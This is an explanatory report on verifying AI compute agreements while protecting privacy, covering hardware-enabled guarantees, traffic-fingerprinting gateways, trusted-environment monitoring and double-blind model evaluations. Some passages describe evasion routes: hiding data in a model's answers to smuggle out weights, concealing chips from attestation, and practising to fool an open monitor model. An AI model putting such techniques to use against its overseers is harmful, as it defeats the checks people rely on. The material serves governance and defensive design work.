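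However, a regulator that can choose its questions could combine these one-bit answers to estimate the total. It could ask next whether the total was below 5 × 10²⁴, then, if not, whether it was below 7.5 × 10²⁴, and so on. Ten such questions would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. To prevent this, the parties have to fix in advance which questions the regulator may ask and how often.

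*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) claimed that local checks would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections. In April 2025 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, called key parts of the original vision probably infeasible, at least for early versions. It gives several reasons:

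- A chip cannot observe intent. It does the same calculations to find a flaw in a program whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.
- Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check automatically against a developer who is trying to cheat.
- Nobody could justify complete trust in a new enclosure that had not seen wide use, so inspectors would have to examine some of the devices. To find them, they would need a register of owners and locations.

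The last reason brings back the central register that the design was meant to avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year, while a full FlexHEG system could take several years. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep a global register on a blockchain, which might prevent one government from controlling the only copy but could also let more people read the register.

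A guarantee processor could also enforce the rule itself, for example by stopping a training run when it reaches a limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) note in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the owner would then not have to tell the regulator anything. Enforcement on the chip could be the most private option, but it gives the most power to whoever writes the rules.

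The 2025 report argues that devices that only verify would give states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This is weak reassurance, because a government will probably use a check that costs almost nothing far more often than one that requires a team of inspectors.

### Equipment that neither side has to trust

An information barrier works only if both the host and the inspector trust the device. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that it shows a green light whatever it measures. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype around the 1970s processor used in the Apple II. They reasoned that its designers were unlikely to have hidden functions in it for a use nobody had foreseen.

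A processor that old could not keep up with a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative in April 2026, proposes a design in which each side can check the other's equipment. The aim is to let a verifier, such as a foreign government, confirm that a data centre has not secretly sent out the results of undeclared work. It would work as follows:

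1. A gateway sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
2. Both sides help to choose the random numbers that the gateway needs. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result.
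3. The verifier's processor calculates hashes of the traffic's contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything on that line. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else has left. The operator also controls the timing of the hashes, so the processor can't signal by speeding up or slowing down, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that the operator hasn't altered them.
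5. The operator stores the original traffic. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks the data against the hash and repeats the computation.

| Party | During normal operation | After a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Hashes and the times they arrived | Also whether the data matched and complied |
| Secure facility | Nothing | The data behind the chosen hashes |
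| Operator | All the stored traffic | Also which hashes the verifier chose |

The verifier cannot turn a hash back into a customer's question. The number of hashes might still show how busy the data centre is, unless the gateway sends them at a constant rate.

The design poses a larger privacy risk inside the data centre. The operator must keep the full contents of its traffic, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement requires. Keeping the records there protects customers from the foreign verifier but creates an archive that the host state could demand or an intruder could steal.

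A dishonest operator could also hide data in a language model's answers. Repeating a calculation does not always give the same answer, so the checks must allow small differences, which leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could greatly reduce the amount of data an operator can hide this way, and some developers have already published such software.

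The design is untested beyond a simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. That is some 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre, although other engineers have built packet-rewriting devices that run at full speed. By the proposal's estimate, a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also relies on inspectors being able to rule out every other way to get data out of the building, such as a hidden cable or radio.

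The hashes don't depend on the chipmaker's keys, so a state that controls the chipmaker could not use those keys to forge them. The state where the data centre is located would have more opportunity to cheat, since it could help the operator build a hidden exit.

### Keys, logs and legal limits

Some records will have to exist, so the remaining safeguards limit who can use them or change what the chips do. Most of these safeguards are weaker against the chipmaker's own government than against anyone else.

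| Safeguard | Could a state that controls the maker override it? | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Keys split among several states | Hard on chips already sold; possible on new ones unless others check production | Slow updates and vetoes |
| Public log of every query | Yes, with firmware that answers unlogged requests | May warn suspects |
| Open designs | Yes, in the parts that outsiders can't examine | Attackers can study the design too |
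| Court orders | Yes, by changing the law | Delay |
| Expiry dates | Yes, by copying the records first | Lost evidence |
| Ban on remote disabling | Yes, if the maker alone can still sign updates | Smuggled chips keep working |

Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip accept new firmware only if *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. If the parties are five states and *k* = 4, no state can change the rules alone, but any two can block a change. By contrast, the Clipper chip's two escrow agents both answered to the US president.

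A high *k* protects against abuse but slows urgent security fixes. It could also let two of the five states shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign updates, because the proposal would let chips stop working unless they install an update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues would therefore let any chip return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, that no later update could remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls such a fallback a "bill of rights".

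A state that controls the maker would struggle to evade this limit on chips already sold if the chips' permanent code checks the signatures. But it could order the maker to put a different public key in next year's chips, or to hide a way around the check in them. To detect this, other states would have to monitor the factory and take apart a random sample of chips.

With a public log, a chip would answer a request only if the log already contained it. An entry could give the agency, date, legal basis and number of chips without naming the owner. If an agency with permission for 10,000 checks a month had logged 300,000, journalists and legislators could ask why. Agencies could keep the details of an investigation sealed for some months to avoid warning a smuggler. But the log would cover only requests to chips, so a state could bypass it by ordering a cloud company to hand over its own customer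 records.

Open designs make secret changes easier to find. If engineers publish a program's source code and build it in a repeatable way, anyone can rebuild it and get an identical file with the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Hardware is harder to check because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, though Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points to open security-chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as progress.

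Requiring a court order means that someone outside the agency seeking the data must approve the request. This helps only if the court can refuse and somebody can challenge the request. The June amendment to the Chip Security Act weakens this check because it exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court procedures. A chip owner in Malaysia would also have to rely on the courts of the country monitoring its chips.

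Deleting records after a set time protects owners from future governments as well as the present one. A regulator could encrypt each month's records with a separate key and destroy the key after a year. But deletion can also hinder investigations. In the Athens wiretapping case, missing logs made it harder to find the intruders or clear innocent people. A reasonable compromise would be to delete records of successful checks quickly and keep records of failed ones until investigators had resolved them. However, nobody could prove that a state had not copied the records before they expired.

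A ban on remote disabling is hard to define. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* separates the mechanism that reacts to tampering from the guarantee processor, so that no one can trigger it remotely. But a chip that needs a new licence or update every three months can also be disabled remotely, by withholding the licence or update. An effective ban would have to cover expiring licences, forced updates and revoked certificates that stop a chip from working.

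Dalrymple originally proposed that chips reject any future rule that would undermine their owners' privacy. According to the 2025 report, this is probably infeasible in early versions because permanent code would need exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home". Even if engineers could write these definitions, the governments that control the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

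### Monitoring the use of AI in protected environments

The encryption that keeps a cloud company from reading its customers' conversations with an AI system could also hide dangerous uses, such as help with a biological weapon. Gloria Z proposes checking the process instead of the person. Every request would have to pass through the same safety filters, access controls and logging software, and the hardware would attest that exactly this software was running. An auditor would examine the software and the attestations without reading anyone's chats. If a filter flagged a conversation, another protected system with its own privacy rules would determine the response.

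Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services that customers can verify. Gloria Z argues that regulators could build on these because the companies already have commercial reasons to make the technology work.

However, an attestation covers only one protected environment, and the operator could start another on the same machine without the filters. If an operator hid 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, those 100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days, enough to reach a limit suggested in one proposed treaty. An auditor would therefore also need evidence of everything else the data centre's chips were doing, perhaps from power use or network traffic.

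Critics argue that limited monitoring is easy to widen. Someone could change the instructions of a filter that looks for weapon recipes so that it looks for political opinions, and the user would not notice. They also argue that agencies that want broad surveillance would support the limited version, then drop the privacy protections once every AI service had the necessary software. A related objection in the debate over *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* is that if developers learn to train powerful models over the ordinary internet, governments that promised to watch only special chips would have to watch much more.

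The history of printer dots and of the FBI's plans for compulsory encryption supports the critics' claims about motive. It doesn't show that every limited system will expand, but people who rely on a limit need a way to enforce it themselves.

The best reply so far, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, addresses that point. It proposes that the monitor and the monitored party both sign a plan stating exactly what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model inside a trusted execution environment then carries out the plan. The model never evaluates questions outside the plan, and any change to the plan requires new signatures from both sides.

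*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes how this could work between an AI company and a business customer:

1. Both sign the plan, which might allow only the question of whether any conversation concerns bioweapons.
2. The protected environment creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The AI company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores the result, which it cannot read.
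4. When the company submits a question, the environment decrypts the conversations internally, checks that the plan permits the question, and releases only the agreed answer.

If each answer is one bit and the company may ask one question a week, it can learn at most 52 bits a year. A log records the signatures, results and appeals, but not the conversations. The customer can appeal a false alarm by asking the same environment a follow-up question, for example to show that a suspicious name belongs to a product.

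The developers admit their demonstration is not yet secure, since anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data. Because the language model is open, a customer could also practise fooling it on a private copy. One suggested defence is to choose at random among several models, so that a trick would have to work on all of them.

The two signatures would prevent an AI company from quietly widening its monitoring. They would do less against a government that could order both parties to sign a new plan, or make signing a condition of using the service. Even then, the customer would know about the change, which is better than a secret filter. The protection would be stronger if the second signature came from someone outside that government's control, such as a foreign regulator.

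Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker not to certify false keys, which Gloria Z calls her biggest open question.

### The OpenMined audits

Two organisations signing a plan must agree on exactly what a computer will do with their secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to allow the test without revealing the model.

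Each organisation first published a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test program, and both organisations read and approved it. The real material then went through encrypted connections to a protected environment on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The program ran, sent the results to the researcher, and shut down. Both organisations also had a log of the recorded actions.

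The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Most of that time went to getting people to agree. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total.

The trial put neither side's secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. It showed that the organisations could follow the procedure, but did not test whether the procedure would protect anything valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that such a test remained to be done.

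*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test with real secrets on both sides, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had seen before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions.

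*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also describes how each side could hide parts of its program from the other. The environment checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This proved too difficult for Gemini, because the model needed some of Google's proprietary functions. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

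Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. The test is good evidence that such a system can keep questions from accidentally leaking into training, but weaker evidence that it could stop a cloud company determined to read them. The design assumes that the cloud provider and the hardware maker will not work together against a user. That assumption is uncomfortable for a foreign evaluator worried about the US government, because Google, Nvidia and Intel, which made the protected processor, are all American.

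Human effort is the main obstacle, as it was in 2024. The 2026 test also used a single H100, while the largest models need many connected chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to encrypted clusters next.
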